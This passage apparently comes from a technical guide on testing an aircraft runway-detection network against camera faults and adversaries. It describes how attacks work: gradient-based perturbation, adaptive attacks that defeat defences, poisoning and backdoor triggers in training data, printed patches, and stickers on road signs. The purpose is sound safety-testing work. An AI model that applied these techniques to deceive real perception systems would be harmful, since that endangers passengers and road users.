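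One way to find such failures is *failure modes and effects analysis*. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the causes and effects of each failure, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci applied this method to a car's colour camera in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020). They listed 26 failures, ranging from a scratched lens to a processor that sends no image, but could not rank them because they found no reference data to support credible risk ratings.

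Another way to find these inputs is to apply *guide words* to each part of the system. Engineers ask what would happen if the part's output were absent, late, partial or wrong, which gives 24 questions for six parts. For example, a partial output from the data link could be an image whose lower half never arrives, and a late output from the receiving software could come from a queue that always delivers an old frame.

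The two methods complement each other. Ceccarelli and Secci's analysis ends at the camera's output, so it doesn't cover delays and errors in transmission, which engineers can easily find with guide words. The analysis does cover specific camera faults such as a misted lens, which the guide word "wrong" doesn't by itself bring to mind. Engineers also have to consider parts that affect the image without carrying it, such as the camera's mount, clock and power supply.

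### Seven faults of the runway camera

| Fault | Effect on the image | Would a built-in test block it? | How to make test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | Lines hide or displace parts of the scene | Probably not, because the electronics still work | Film through a cracked lens, or draw cracks with software |
| Dead pixels | Black dots or columns that stay in place | Yes, if the camera checks its sensor | Set the same pixels to 0 in every frame of an approach |
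| Frozen frame | The same sharp picture repeats | Yes, if software compares successive frames | Repeat one frame of a recorded approach |
| Late frame | None, but the picture is old | Only if the frame's stated age is reliable | Delay the frames of a recorded approach |
| Wrong exposure | Too dark or too bright, with lost detail | Only in extreme cases | Change the setting on a real camera, or rescale the pixel values |
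| Swapped byte order | Neighbouring pixels change places | Only if the camera sends a known test pattern | Swap the bytes in recorded images |
| Wrong unit in the frame's stated age | None, but an old frame can pass as new | No, because the age check relies on this field | Change the unit in recorded messages and add a delay |

A frozen frame is easy to detect by comparing it with the previous one, because camera noise means that two genuine frames are almost never identical. This comparison doesn't detect late frames, because each one still differs from the one before. If the aircraft approaches at 70 metres per second and every frame arrives 0.8 seconds late, the computed position is 56 metres behind the aircraft.

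Swapped byte order is less obvious. Each 8-bit pixel fits into one byte, so reordering bytes doesn't change any pixel's value. But if the receiving software reads bytes in groups of four and reverses each group, some pixels move by three columns. The picture still looks like a runway with slightly ragged edges, but shifts of this size matter when the runway is far away.

The wrong unit leaves the image unchanged but can stop the software from catching old frames. Suppose the software rejects frames more than 200 milliseconds old. If the camera reports a frame's age in milliseconds and the software reads the number as microseconds, a frame that is 3,000 milliseconds old is treated as 3 milliseconds old and accepted. Similar unit mix-ups caused the inliers described by Kaakai and colleagues, but those happened in data management, while this one happens in flight.

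### Why a new camera or self-test changes F

The middle column of the table depends on one design. If the manufacturer adds a comparison of successive frames, F no longer includes long freezes. If the manufacturer replaces the grey-scale camera with a colour camera and converts the images to grey, F then includes failures of the colour filter.

A self-test may only limit how long a fault produces bad images. If the camera sends ten frames a second and tests its sensor every five seconds, a sensor that breaks just after a test can deliver about 50 bad images before the next test. These images still belong to F, so the detector has to cope with five seconds of them, but not with a whole approach of them.

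Changing the equipment can also move a condition from O to F. Ice on the lens of an unheated camera is an effect of the weather. If the designers add a heater that reliably keeps the lens clear, ice appears only after the heater has failed, so it belongs to F. Images of an icy lens then become much rarer, though they may look the same as before.

Research on "sensor faults" often doesn't make this distinction. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) models 16 camera faults, nine of them from the surroundings, such as raindrops and mist. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 41 software routines for camera faults, including 13 for environmental effects. Ashmore and colleagues would place most of these environmental faults in O, so a single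 failure rate for all "sensor faults" gives little information about F.

### Testing detectors on faulty images

Ceccarelli and Secci added 130 versions of their camera failures to photographs of German streets, then ran six car detectors on them. They used 480 photographs for the four single-camera detectors and 500 for the two stereo-camera detectors. They scored each detector by average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false detections, and counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. ResNet50, one of the single-camera detectors, scored 88% on the original photographs.

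| Failure | Versions tested | ResNet50's lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels or lines | 6 | 84% |
| Faint stripes from the sensor | 2 | 84% |
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 78% |
| Broken lens | 16 | 60% |
| Rain on the lens | 5 | 21% |
| Loss of colour | 1 | below 10% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 4 | 7% |

How bad an image looked to people did not predict these scores well. People easily recognise a car in a black-and-white photograph, but none of the detectors had seen altered colours in training, and most scored below 10%. At one level of blur, people could still make out the vehicles, but no detector scored above 60%.

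The good result for dead pixels depends on where the pixels are. Ceccarelli and Secci scattered up to 500 of them at random. If a team randomly scatters 50 over the runway camera's 65,536 pixels and the distant runway occupies 200 pixels, no dead pixel falls on the runway in 86% of the images. Such a test mostly measures the effect of damage to the fields around the runway. The team should also put dead pixels on the runway's corners, where detail matters most for detection.

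A second camera did not always help. Ceccarelli and Secci altered only one image of each stereo pair, but large changes in brightness still severely affected both stereo detectors because the detectors combine the two images. A second camera protects against the loss of the first only if the software can work with a single image.

### Testing vehicles with faulty sensors

An error in one image may not matter if the next is right, so researchers also test complete driving systems. Ceccarelli and Secci used a simulated car that steers by a single camera. It made 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures. It had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with faint stripes, differences too small to mean much. Blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a completely black image gave the worst results.

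Some drives succeeded even with the black image because the car went straight ahead and met no obstacle. A runway detector could pass an easy test in the same way, for instance if the aircraft is already well aligned and other software extrapolates its path. The test plan should include landing approaches that need a course correction.

The broken lens was among the most harmful faults for the driving software, although most broken-lens images had barely affected the car detectors. The two experiments used different software, tasks and image sizes, so the cause of this difference is unclear. Still, a fault's effect on one model is weak evidence of its effect on another. The paper contradicts itself on 200 dead pixels, calling the driving software robust to them and then citing the collisions they caused as proof that small visual effects matter.

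Tian and colleagues criticise this work for not verifying that the faults caused the collisions, since some collisions also happen without a fault. Ceccarelli and Secci did repeat the drives with clean images, but they report totals instead of pairing each faulty drive with its clean counterpart. Tian and colleagues' own method, FADE, includes this pairing. They used it to test Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

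For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and first ran each one with fault-free sensors. If the car drove safely, they repeated the scenario with several versions of the fault, such as rain streaks of different lengths and angles. A search algorithm kept the versions that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its original path, and varied them further. They ran the whole experiment ten times to account for chance.

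This search found settings under which Apollo violated safety requirements, and the team reproduced more than 60% of the violations in experiments with a real car. Because the search looks for the worst settings, its results show that a fault can lead to an accident, but not how often one would.

Combining sensors is meant to compensate for a fault in one of them. Possenti and colleagues warn that this often relies on the sensors failing independently and agreeing when they work properly. A camera knocked slightly out of position still produces sharp images, and the lidar still measures correctly, but their outputs no longer match. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with each other to detect such faults, and checking time stamps and frame order to detect missing or stale frames.

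### Corrupted images and modelled faults

Benchmarks of corrupted images, which became popular in 2019, apply blur, noise, fog and similar changes to ordinary photographs at graded levels of severity. They make it easy to compare models, but they define only how each image looks, whereas a modelled fault also specifies which part has failed, when the fault begins and ends, and how it changes from frame to frame.

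Tian and colleagues compared their faults with a benchmark of 14 corruptions, 12 of which had a counterpart among the faults, but counterparts can still differ. In the benchmark, for example, rain falls through the scene, while in their faults it lies on the lens or the lidar. Falling rain changes with every frame, but a drop on the lens can cover the same corner of the runway for seconds. Frozen and late frames have no counterpart among corruptions of single images, because their pixels are all correct.

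Possenti and colleagues' routines work on whole recordings. The user sets a *burst* (a run of consecutive frames with the fault) and one of four severities, from mild to extreme. A crack keeps the same shape throughout the burst, while a passing disturbance takes a new form in each frame. One routine delays camera images by one, two, four or eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. For every frame, the software records the fault, the affected part, the severity and the random seed, so another team can recreate the same images. Possenti and colleagues show examples but have not yet measured how any detector performs on them.

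### Does an artificial fault resemble a real one?

Software can reproduce faults in digital data exactly. If it repeats a frame, delays it or swaps its bytes, the model receives the same numbers as it would after the real fault. Testers still have to establish how often the real fault occurs and how long it lasts.

Sensor faults are harder to reproduce because the camera processes the image after they occur. Its processor sharpens the image and removes noise, which can spread a dead pixel's black dot or partly hide it. Possenti and colleagues insert their faults after this processing so that their routines don't need access to a manufacturer's software, but their dead pixels may therefore look crisper than real ones. Wrong exposure is hard to reproduce for a similar reason. If a bright runway has already reached the maximum pixel value of 255, darkening the image turns it into a flat grey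 area, whereas a real underexposed image would still show the runway markings.

Imitations of optical faults are the least certain to be realistic. Ceccarelli and Secci laid pictures of scratched glass over their photographs. This hides parts of the scene, but a real crack also bends light and can shift a runway edge by several pixels. Possenti and colleagues imitated this bending, although they say their routines approximate the visible symptoms rather than simulate the physics.

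The choice of picture can determine the test result. ResNet50's score ranged from 21% to 87% across five different pictures of raindrops, so an engineer who had tried only the mildest would have concluded that rain on the lens was harmless.

Severity levels have the same weakness. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated theirs against damaged sensors, and they leave a comparison with real recordings of rain and snow to future work. "Severe" therefore refers to a software setting, and a detector that passes the test for severe cracks may still fail with a crack that a mechanic would call minor.

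To check an artificial crack, a team could mount an undamaged camera and one with a cracked lens side by side on a test aircraft that doesn't rely on either. It would then draw the crack into the undamaged camera's images, pair each with the cracked camera's image of the same scene, and compare the detector's errors on each pair, as in the check of simulated landings. A match for one crack doesn't validate the method for all cracks, so the team needs several damaged lenses, preferably ones that broke in service.

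Recordings from service are useful but biased, because an airline mainly keeps images of faults that somebody noticed, whereas F consists largely of faults that the self-tests miss. Real-car experiments by Tian and colleagues confirm many of the consequences found in simulation. This does not show that the simulated images are realistic, since a car may brake too late under both a crude imitation of a fault and the real fault, even if the images differ.

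### Which faults, and in which conditions?

A test set can be complete for F only relative to a list of faults. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments, in which "hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios" is a claim that needs its own support. They call a reason to doubt such a claim a *defeater*. For the runway detector, one defeater would be a signal converter missing from the architecture diagram, because nobody would have asked how it can fail.

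Once engineers have the list of faults, they can combine it with the ODD. Every fault should appear with every value of every ODD parameter, such as a cracked lens with low sun. For the seven faults in the table and the ten parameters with five values each, five tests per fault are enough, because each test can use a new value of every parameter. That makes 35 tests, or 140 if each fault has four severities. As with other coverage counts, one image per combination is only a minimum.

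These combinations matter because a fault can be harmless in easy conditions. A scratch may be invisible at midday but scatter light across the whole image when the sun is low. Possenti and colleagues describe a crack that lets moisture into the lens. Condensation then forms around the crack, and together they distort the image more than either would alone.

A moderate fault is often more dangerous than the most severe one. A black frame is easy to detect and reject, but a frame that is somewhat too dark may pass the self-test and still hide the runway. Engineers should therefore run many tests just below the severity at which the self-test detects the fault. They can find this threshold by increasing the fault in small steps.

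A fault's duration needs the same attention, because software that averages positions over a second can tolerate one bad frame but not ten in a row. A monitor that compares each frame with the one before can also miss a fault that develops slowly, which is why some of Possenti and colleagues' routines for ageing parts gradually increase the fault from mild to extreme.

Seven faults form 21 pairs, and testing every pair at every severity and in all conditions would take many tests. Tian and colleagues combine faults only if they have the same environmental cause, such as a strong light that blinds both camera and lidar, because unrelated faults rarely coincide. This reasoning fails if the first fault can go unnoticed. Suppose two faults each occur once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both begin in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if only an inspection every 1,000 hours would reveal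 the first, it is present on average 0.5% of the time. The second then occurs while the first is present about once in 20 million hours, 500 times as often.

The wrong unit in the frame's age is such a hidden fault. It is harmless while frames arrive on time but becomes dangerous when one freezes or arrives late. The test plan should therefore include pairs of faults in which one causes the other or disables the check for it.

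### Fault rates and test numbers

A test set in which faults appear as often as they do in operation would contain almost none. If the checks miss a cracked lens in one landing in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 landings has about a 10% chance of including such a landing. Teams therefore decide how many tests to run for each fault, then weight the results by the fault rates.

Suppose the team tests 300 approaches with a cracked lens and finds no wrong positions. The team can then be 95% confident that the detector gives a wrong position in less than about 1% of such approaches. Multiplying this by the fault rate gives a bound of one in ten million landings. That bound is only as reliable as the fault rate, which is unknown for many camera faults. If cracks are ten times as common as assumed, the bound rises to one in a million landings, but the 1% bound for approaches with a cracked lens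 stays the same, so teams should report both.

The cracks also need to vary across the 300 approaches. If the team draws the same crack into all of them, it learns how the detector performs with that crack but very little about others.

The number of versions of each fault can also distort an average. Of Ceccarelli and Secci's 130 versions, 36 show dirt and one shows lens flare, so an average over all 130 would count dirt 36 times as heavily as flare, whether or not dirt is more common. Ceccarelli and Secci avoid this by discussing each failure separately.

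### What counts as a pass

When the input is faulty, a correct output is acceptable, but the component may also withhold a position, or the aircraft may switch to another source. Which response is good enough depends on the fault. Two dead pixels hardly justify withholding a position, but the component can't produce a reliable box from a frame that is mostly black.

A correct box on a frozen frame isn't enough to pass the test, because the position computed from it is out of date. Testers have to check the position the aircraft uses, or whether the software around the model rejected the frame in time.

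Published experiments use other criteria. Ceccarelli and Secci count a drive as failed if the car collides or runs out of time, so a car that stops safely and stays there also fails. Tian and colleagues record a safety violation if the car doesn't reach a destination that it reached with working sensors, even if it noticed its broken camera and pulled over. Both studies' failure counts therefore mix dangerous behaviour with responses that an aircraft designer might want.

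A clearer report counts each outcome separately. For example, in 300 approaches with a cracked lens, the detector might give a correct position in 240, refuse to give one in 45 and give a wrong one in 15. It would then be right in 80% of the approaches and avoid a wrong position in 95%. Both figures are needed, because the first doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong positions, and a component that refused every image would score 100% on the second. The team also has to measure how often the detector refuses with an undamaged camera and set a limit on that rate.

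A refusal is safe only if the aircraft has something else to rely on. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor includes a "health guard", which would be a natural place for the camera checks, and covers recovery actions separately. For the runway detector, recovery might mean using satellite positioning or abandoning the landing. The team has to test the switch to this fallback with the same faults, at the lowest height from which the crew could still go around. If one electrical fault can disable both the camera and the satellite receiver, the test must include the loss of both.

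## What does complete testing mean against an adversary?

Weather and faults occur regardless of the runway detector's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. An attacker can wait for a night landing and choose the change to the image that causes the largest error. The inputs in A therefore have no natural frequencies for a test set to match. Even a complete record of past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers look for other weaknesses once a manufacturer has removed one.

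An input chosen by an attacker can be far worse than a random one. Suppose one part of the detector multiplies each of the 65,536 pixel values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results, and the detector misses the runway if this sum falls by 10. Random noise that moves every pixel 2 grey levels up or down typically changes the sum by about 0.5, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can darken the pixels with positive weights by 2 levels and brighten the others by 2. Every change then lowers the sum, which falls by 65,536 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 131.

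A tester could try random noise for years without seeing a fall of 10. The detector's average score under noise would be almost perfect, yet an attacker could make it fail every time with changes of the same size.

### Describing the attacker

Engineers define A through a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Here are three possible attackers who want the runway detector to report a wrong position:

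| Attacker | Can change | Resulting inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A person near the airport | Objects and lights in the camera's view | Real views with something added |
| A person with access to the camera's data link | Every pixel of every frame | Any array in I |
| A supplier of training images | Part of the training data | Ordinary views that contain a secret trigger |

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers by their knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows the algorithm or has the model's source code, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Greater knowledge makes harmful inputs easier to find, but it doesn't change which inputs an attacker can send.

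Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker may be able to build a copy from its answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who used 1,150 queries to recover a credit-risk model in ten minutes. Passwords also don't prevent attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign, and seven of the eleven kinds of deliberate attack they list involve no unauthorised access in the usual technical sense.

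### Small changes to an image

The most common threat model in research lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. For an image x and a limit ε (epsilon), the permitted inputs are

B(x, ε) = {x′ in I : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i}.

This is the *perturbation set* of x. Here the distance between two images is the largest change at any pixel, so the set is a box centred on x. The model is *robust* at x if it answers correctly for every x′ in the box. Research papers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so they write a limit of 2 grey levels as 2/255. With that limit, each pixel can take up to five values, so the box around a single runway image contains up to 5^65,536 images, or about 5 × 10^45,807.

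Other definitions of distance give other sets. Under the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), moving every pixel by 2 levels gives a distance of 512. A limit of 1,000 would allow this, but would also allow an attacker to erase the distant runway from the earlier example, at a distance of 849. Erasing the runway would change the correct answer, so the requirement would make no sense.

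Engineers also have to define what counts as a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues write that, for the small object detector in the 2026 verification competition, at least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. For the runway detector, the corners of the box must also stay in place.

### Attacks that the formula leaves out

A person on the ground can place an object in view but can't adjust single pixels. A printed panel that fills 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.6% of the image, but it can change those pixels by 100 levels or more, far beyond a limit of 2. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes physical attacks with printed patches, camouflage patterns and laser light. These attacks are harder than altering a stored image because they have to work while the distance, angle and light change.

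False sensor signals can consist of ordinary images, as in the replayed approach described earlier. The aircraft might detect that the position computed from the images disagrees with its satellite position, unless the attacker falsifies the satellite signal too.

An attacker can use malformed data, such as a message whose header states the wrong image size, to target the software around the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues include such ordinary software exploits in their list. A message in the wrong format is outside I, and therefore outside A, but it can do harm if the decoding software mishandles it, so a security test has to include some inputs from outside I.

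An attacker can also *poison* the training data before the component exists. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. When malicious samples made up 8% of the data, the predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. Ordinary test data could reveal damage on this scale.

A *backdoor* is harder to find, because the poisoned model behaves normally until it receives an input with a particular trigger. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel pattern in one corner would have 256^25 ≈ 10^60 patterns to try. The trigger could also be an everyday object, such as a yellow van beside the runway, in which case the dangerous images belong to O as well. Ashmore and colleagues list the detection of backdoors as an open challenge (DM01). They advise developers to get existing data sets from trustworthy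 sources and to protect them against changes in transit.

### What attacks and proofs can establish

To test robustness, engineers attack the model themselves. A common method, *projected gradient descent*, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process, keeping the image within the perturbation set.

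If the attack succeeds, it produces an image that anyone can run through the model to confirm the weakness. The set may still contain a harmful image if the attack fails, and only a formal proof can rule that out.

Suppose engineers check a model's robustness on 1,000 runway images, with changes limited to 2 grey levels. An attack causes a wrong answer on 300 of them, including any the model already got wrong. A verification tool proves that the model is robust on 550. On the other 150, the attack fails and the tool runs out of time. The model is therefore robust on between 55% and 70% of the images.

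A stronger attack can lower the upper figure, and a faster verifier can raise the lower one. Neither figure can cross the true value unless the tool that produced it has a bug. Reporting only the 70% figure would count all 150 undecided images as robust.

These figures apply to the 1,000 images. If the images are a random sample of independent landings, sampling error widens the range to roughly 52–73% for landings in general. The model might still fail on an input close to a new image, because each proof covers only the box around one stored image.

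Such a box is so small that a second photograph of the same view usually falls outside it. If camera noise has a standard deviation of just one grey level, two photographs from the same position differ by 3 or more levels at about 5,000 pixels. The 550 proofs are evidence about how the model behaves near typical images, but they don't cover the images it will receive in flight.

### Defences that passed their own tests

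The upper figure is only as reliable as the attack used to obtain it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) notes that it is hard to tell whether a new defence works or just hasn't been tested against the right attack. The competition's organisers therefore ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence.

Suppose a team rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the runway detector. Projected gradient descent now fails on almost every image, because most tiny changes disappear in the rounding and the method finds no direction in which the error grows. But a change of 2 levels can still push many pixels over a rounding boundary. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation while searching, then check the result on the real detector. A test that takes the defence into account in this way is an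 *adaptive* evaluation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common this problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be secure against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine worked by making the search direction hard to compute. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set.

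Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. Developers have little incentive to keep looking for an attack that would break their own defence, which is a reason to have an independent team do it.

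A few checks can expose a weak attack. A larger limit should never make the attack less successful, because every image allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. With a limit of 255 levels, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the attack should always succeed. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) summarises further advice from Carlini and colleagues, who recommend trying both attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer and attacks for which any wrong answer counts, varying the settings, and keeping those that work best.

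Developers can also add images altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ashmore and colleagues note that this can reduce misclassification. But if the final test uses the same attack as the training, it mainly shows that the model has learned to resist that attack.

The developers of the verification tool α,β-CROWN contributed a problem set to the annual competition to demonstrate this. Some of its networks have built-in failures that projected gradient descent, the usual attack, rarely finds. A tool that claims to have proved such a network robust must have a bug, even though the attack usually finds no failure either.

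### Proofs and certificates in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition grew from 25 problem sets in 2025 (Kaulen et al.) to 30 in 2026. One of the new sets uses image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. Before the competition, the set's proposer ran the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the undecided images to those proved robust, which gives the largest share that could be robust.

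| Images and limit | Classifier | Correct without attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
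| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. In the first two rows, the range for the wide classifier includes the whole range for the standard one. The standard classifier has more proofs, but these results do not show which of the two is more robust, because there are enough undecided images to reverse the order.

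Training a classifier to be robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The classifiers trained for a limit of 8 levels get only about 57% of these right. A runway detector with that accuracy would be useless, even with proofs of its robustness.

For the competition, the proposer selected 60 of these problems, 36 of which had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or remained unsolved. With about six minutes per problem, the winning tool solved 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. On a set of 200 problems for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it proved 127 and found counterexamples for 33.

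Competition scores are not estimates of robustness, because proposers often select problems for their difficulty. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a set for two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and removed every image that a simple method could prove robust or that an attack with 1,000 restarts could defeat. These networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with 138 million in the competition's largest network, and the perturbation limit was a single grey level.

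*Randomised certificates* avoid the limit on network size. The component makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the model's most frequent answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if this answer wins with a probability of at least p, above one half, no change shorter than

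r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here r is a straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. Engineers have to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

Suppose the runway detector only has to decide whether a runway is present, with σ = 20 grey levels and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certificate covers changes up to a distance of about 46.5. An attacker who changed 200 pixels by 3 levels each (a distance of 42) would fail. But changing every pixel by 2 levels gives a distance of 512. To cover that change at the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation of 220 levels, which would hide the runway.

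Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes within a distance equal to half the brightness range of one pixel value. Their network had about 25 million parameters, far more than most networks that tools can verify exactly. But the certificate applies to the model's majority answer across many noisy copies of an image, so an aircraft would have to run the model many times on every frame.

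Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, also offer probabilistic results. They run the network on sampled inputs and use conformal prediction to derive limits that the outputs for further samples will rarely exceed. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV's version scales better to large networks. However, if a limit holds for 99.9% of randomly drawn inputs, an attacker can still look for the other 0.1%. Randomised smoothing doesn't have this weakness, because the defender draws the random noise and the result holds for the worst change to the input within the distance r.

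### Stickers on road signs

Experiments with real vehicles give different results from tests on stored images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The attacks used stickers intended to stop the cars from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They assumed a black-box attacker who designs the sticker using a publicly available model and hopes it also works on the car.

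They first reproduced three attacks on the research models that other teams had developed them for, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%. On the cars, the attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, research model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. In one such case, the original paper had reported that the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time when transferred to another model. Results on research models therefore overstated the danger for most combinations but badly understated it for this one.

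Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low success rate to how the cars store recognised signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. An attack that has only a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real moments aren't independent, because the same sticker stays in view, but the contrast is large. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at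 most 6.6%, even for white-box attackers.

The runway detector's designers would face the same trade-off. If the aircraft stores a runway's position after the detector finds it, an attacker will find it harder to hide the runway, but a single false detection will do more damage. Tests of single images can't reveal either effect.

The study covers only two types of sign and, on the commercial cars, only hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they based their explanation on how the cars behaved. They estimate that their results could apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but an update could change how any of these systems responds.

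The sources on landing describe proofs and training methods, not attacks on real aircraft. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attacks as one of three significant challenges for runway detection. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that Kouvaros and colleagues applied formal verification to networks that locate key points for estimating an aircraft's position. It also says that work on vision-based landing typically uses proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes the ODD in detail. In those cases, an outsider can't tell which landing approaches a robustness result covers.

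### Do small perturbations matter?

Researchers disagree about how relevant the formula for small changes is to real attacks. Someone with access to the camera's data link has no reason to stop at 2 grey levels. A person on the ground can make large changes to part of the scene but can't control every pixel. Nobody inspects the runway detector's images during a landing, so an attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small enough for a human to overlook.

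Ashmore and colleagues similarly object that a proof for a region around a point indicates little about which real-world changes the system can tolerate, or which are likely to occur. They point to methods that vary meaningful features, such as fog, and to others that check whether a model's error would cause the whole system to fail.

But translating real changes into a provable set can make the set extremely small. One problem set in the competition, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, covers indoor camera movements on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 0.01 mm in about a seventh of a microsecond.

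Small perturbations are worth studying even without a realistic attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two reasons besides security, which are to test worst-case behaviour and to measure progress towards human abilities, since a change that people hardly notice can reduce a very accurate model to random guessing. Two teams can also compare their results, because the set of allowed perturbations is exactly defined. *Position* (2025) argues that this advantage disappears with large language models because they have no single well-defined task to secure, which makes attacks on them harder to define, solve and evaluate.

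Small perturbations are a useful stress test for the runway detector, but the attacks in the threat model need separate tests. If changes of 2 levels can move the box by ten pixels, the detector relies on fragile details, and engineers should also worry about haze and camera noise. If no such change can move the box that far, engineers still don't know how the detector would respond to a panel beside the runway or a replayed recording.

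### Taking the worst result

One successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, so a balanced test set for A does not need equal numbers of each attack, and engineers can spend most of their effort on attacks that have not yet succeeded. They should also report results for each type of attack separately, because an average depends on which attacks they included.

Suppose the detector gives a wrong position in 30% of tests with faint patterns, 4% with printed panels, 100% with replayed recordings and 0% with malformed messages. The average is 33.5%. If the team adds three more kinds of malformed message, all harmless, the average falls to 19% although the detector is no safer, while the highest rate stays at 100%.

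When several attacks use the same perturbation set, engineers should combine their results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks 200 of 1,000 images, a second breaks 180, and 80 images fall to both. The average success rate is 19%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on every image can break 300, or 30%. The 30% in the earlier example should be calculated this way.

The 6.67% from the road sign study is also an average over combinations. It shows that the published attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars, but it understates the risk to the owner of a car on which one of them works every time.

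Engineers should find the worst result separately for each attacker in the threat model. An attacker who controls the data link can always deceive the detector, so a single worst case across all attackers would be 100% no matter what the developers did about printed panels. With separate figures, engineers can see whether a change to the model helps against a person on the ground.

The statistics for tests without failures don't apply to attacks either. If 3,000 randomly chosen night landings produce no failure, the failure rate at night is very likely below 0.1%. But an attacker's chance of success could still be close to 100% after 3,000 attempted attacks fail, because those attempts were not a random sample of what attackers will do, and attackers learn from their failures.

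### Complete for which attacker?

A test set can be complete for A only relative to a threat model, so what it must cover depends on the attacker. For the person near the airport, engineers can list the kinds of object and light that could appear, where someone could put them, and the conditions in the ODD. They can then check that adaptive attacks have covered every combination, such as a printed panel beside the runway in low sun. As with faults, testing each combination once is a minimum. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a passed test in O, because a better attack may succeed with the same combination.

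For the person with access to the data link, A is the whole of I. No set of test images can be complete, and improving the model would not help against a replayed recording, so the engineers have to change the system. If the camera adds a cryptographic signature and a sequence number to every frame, the receiving software can reject forged and repeated frames before they reach the model. This removes those inputs from A, just as a camera's self-test removes images from F. The engineers still have to test the signature check and protect the key.

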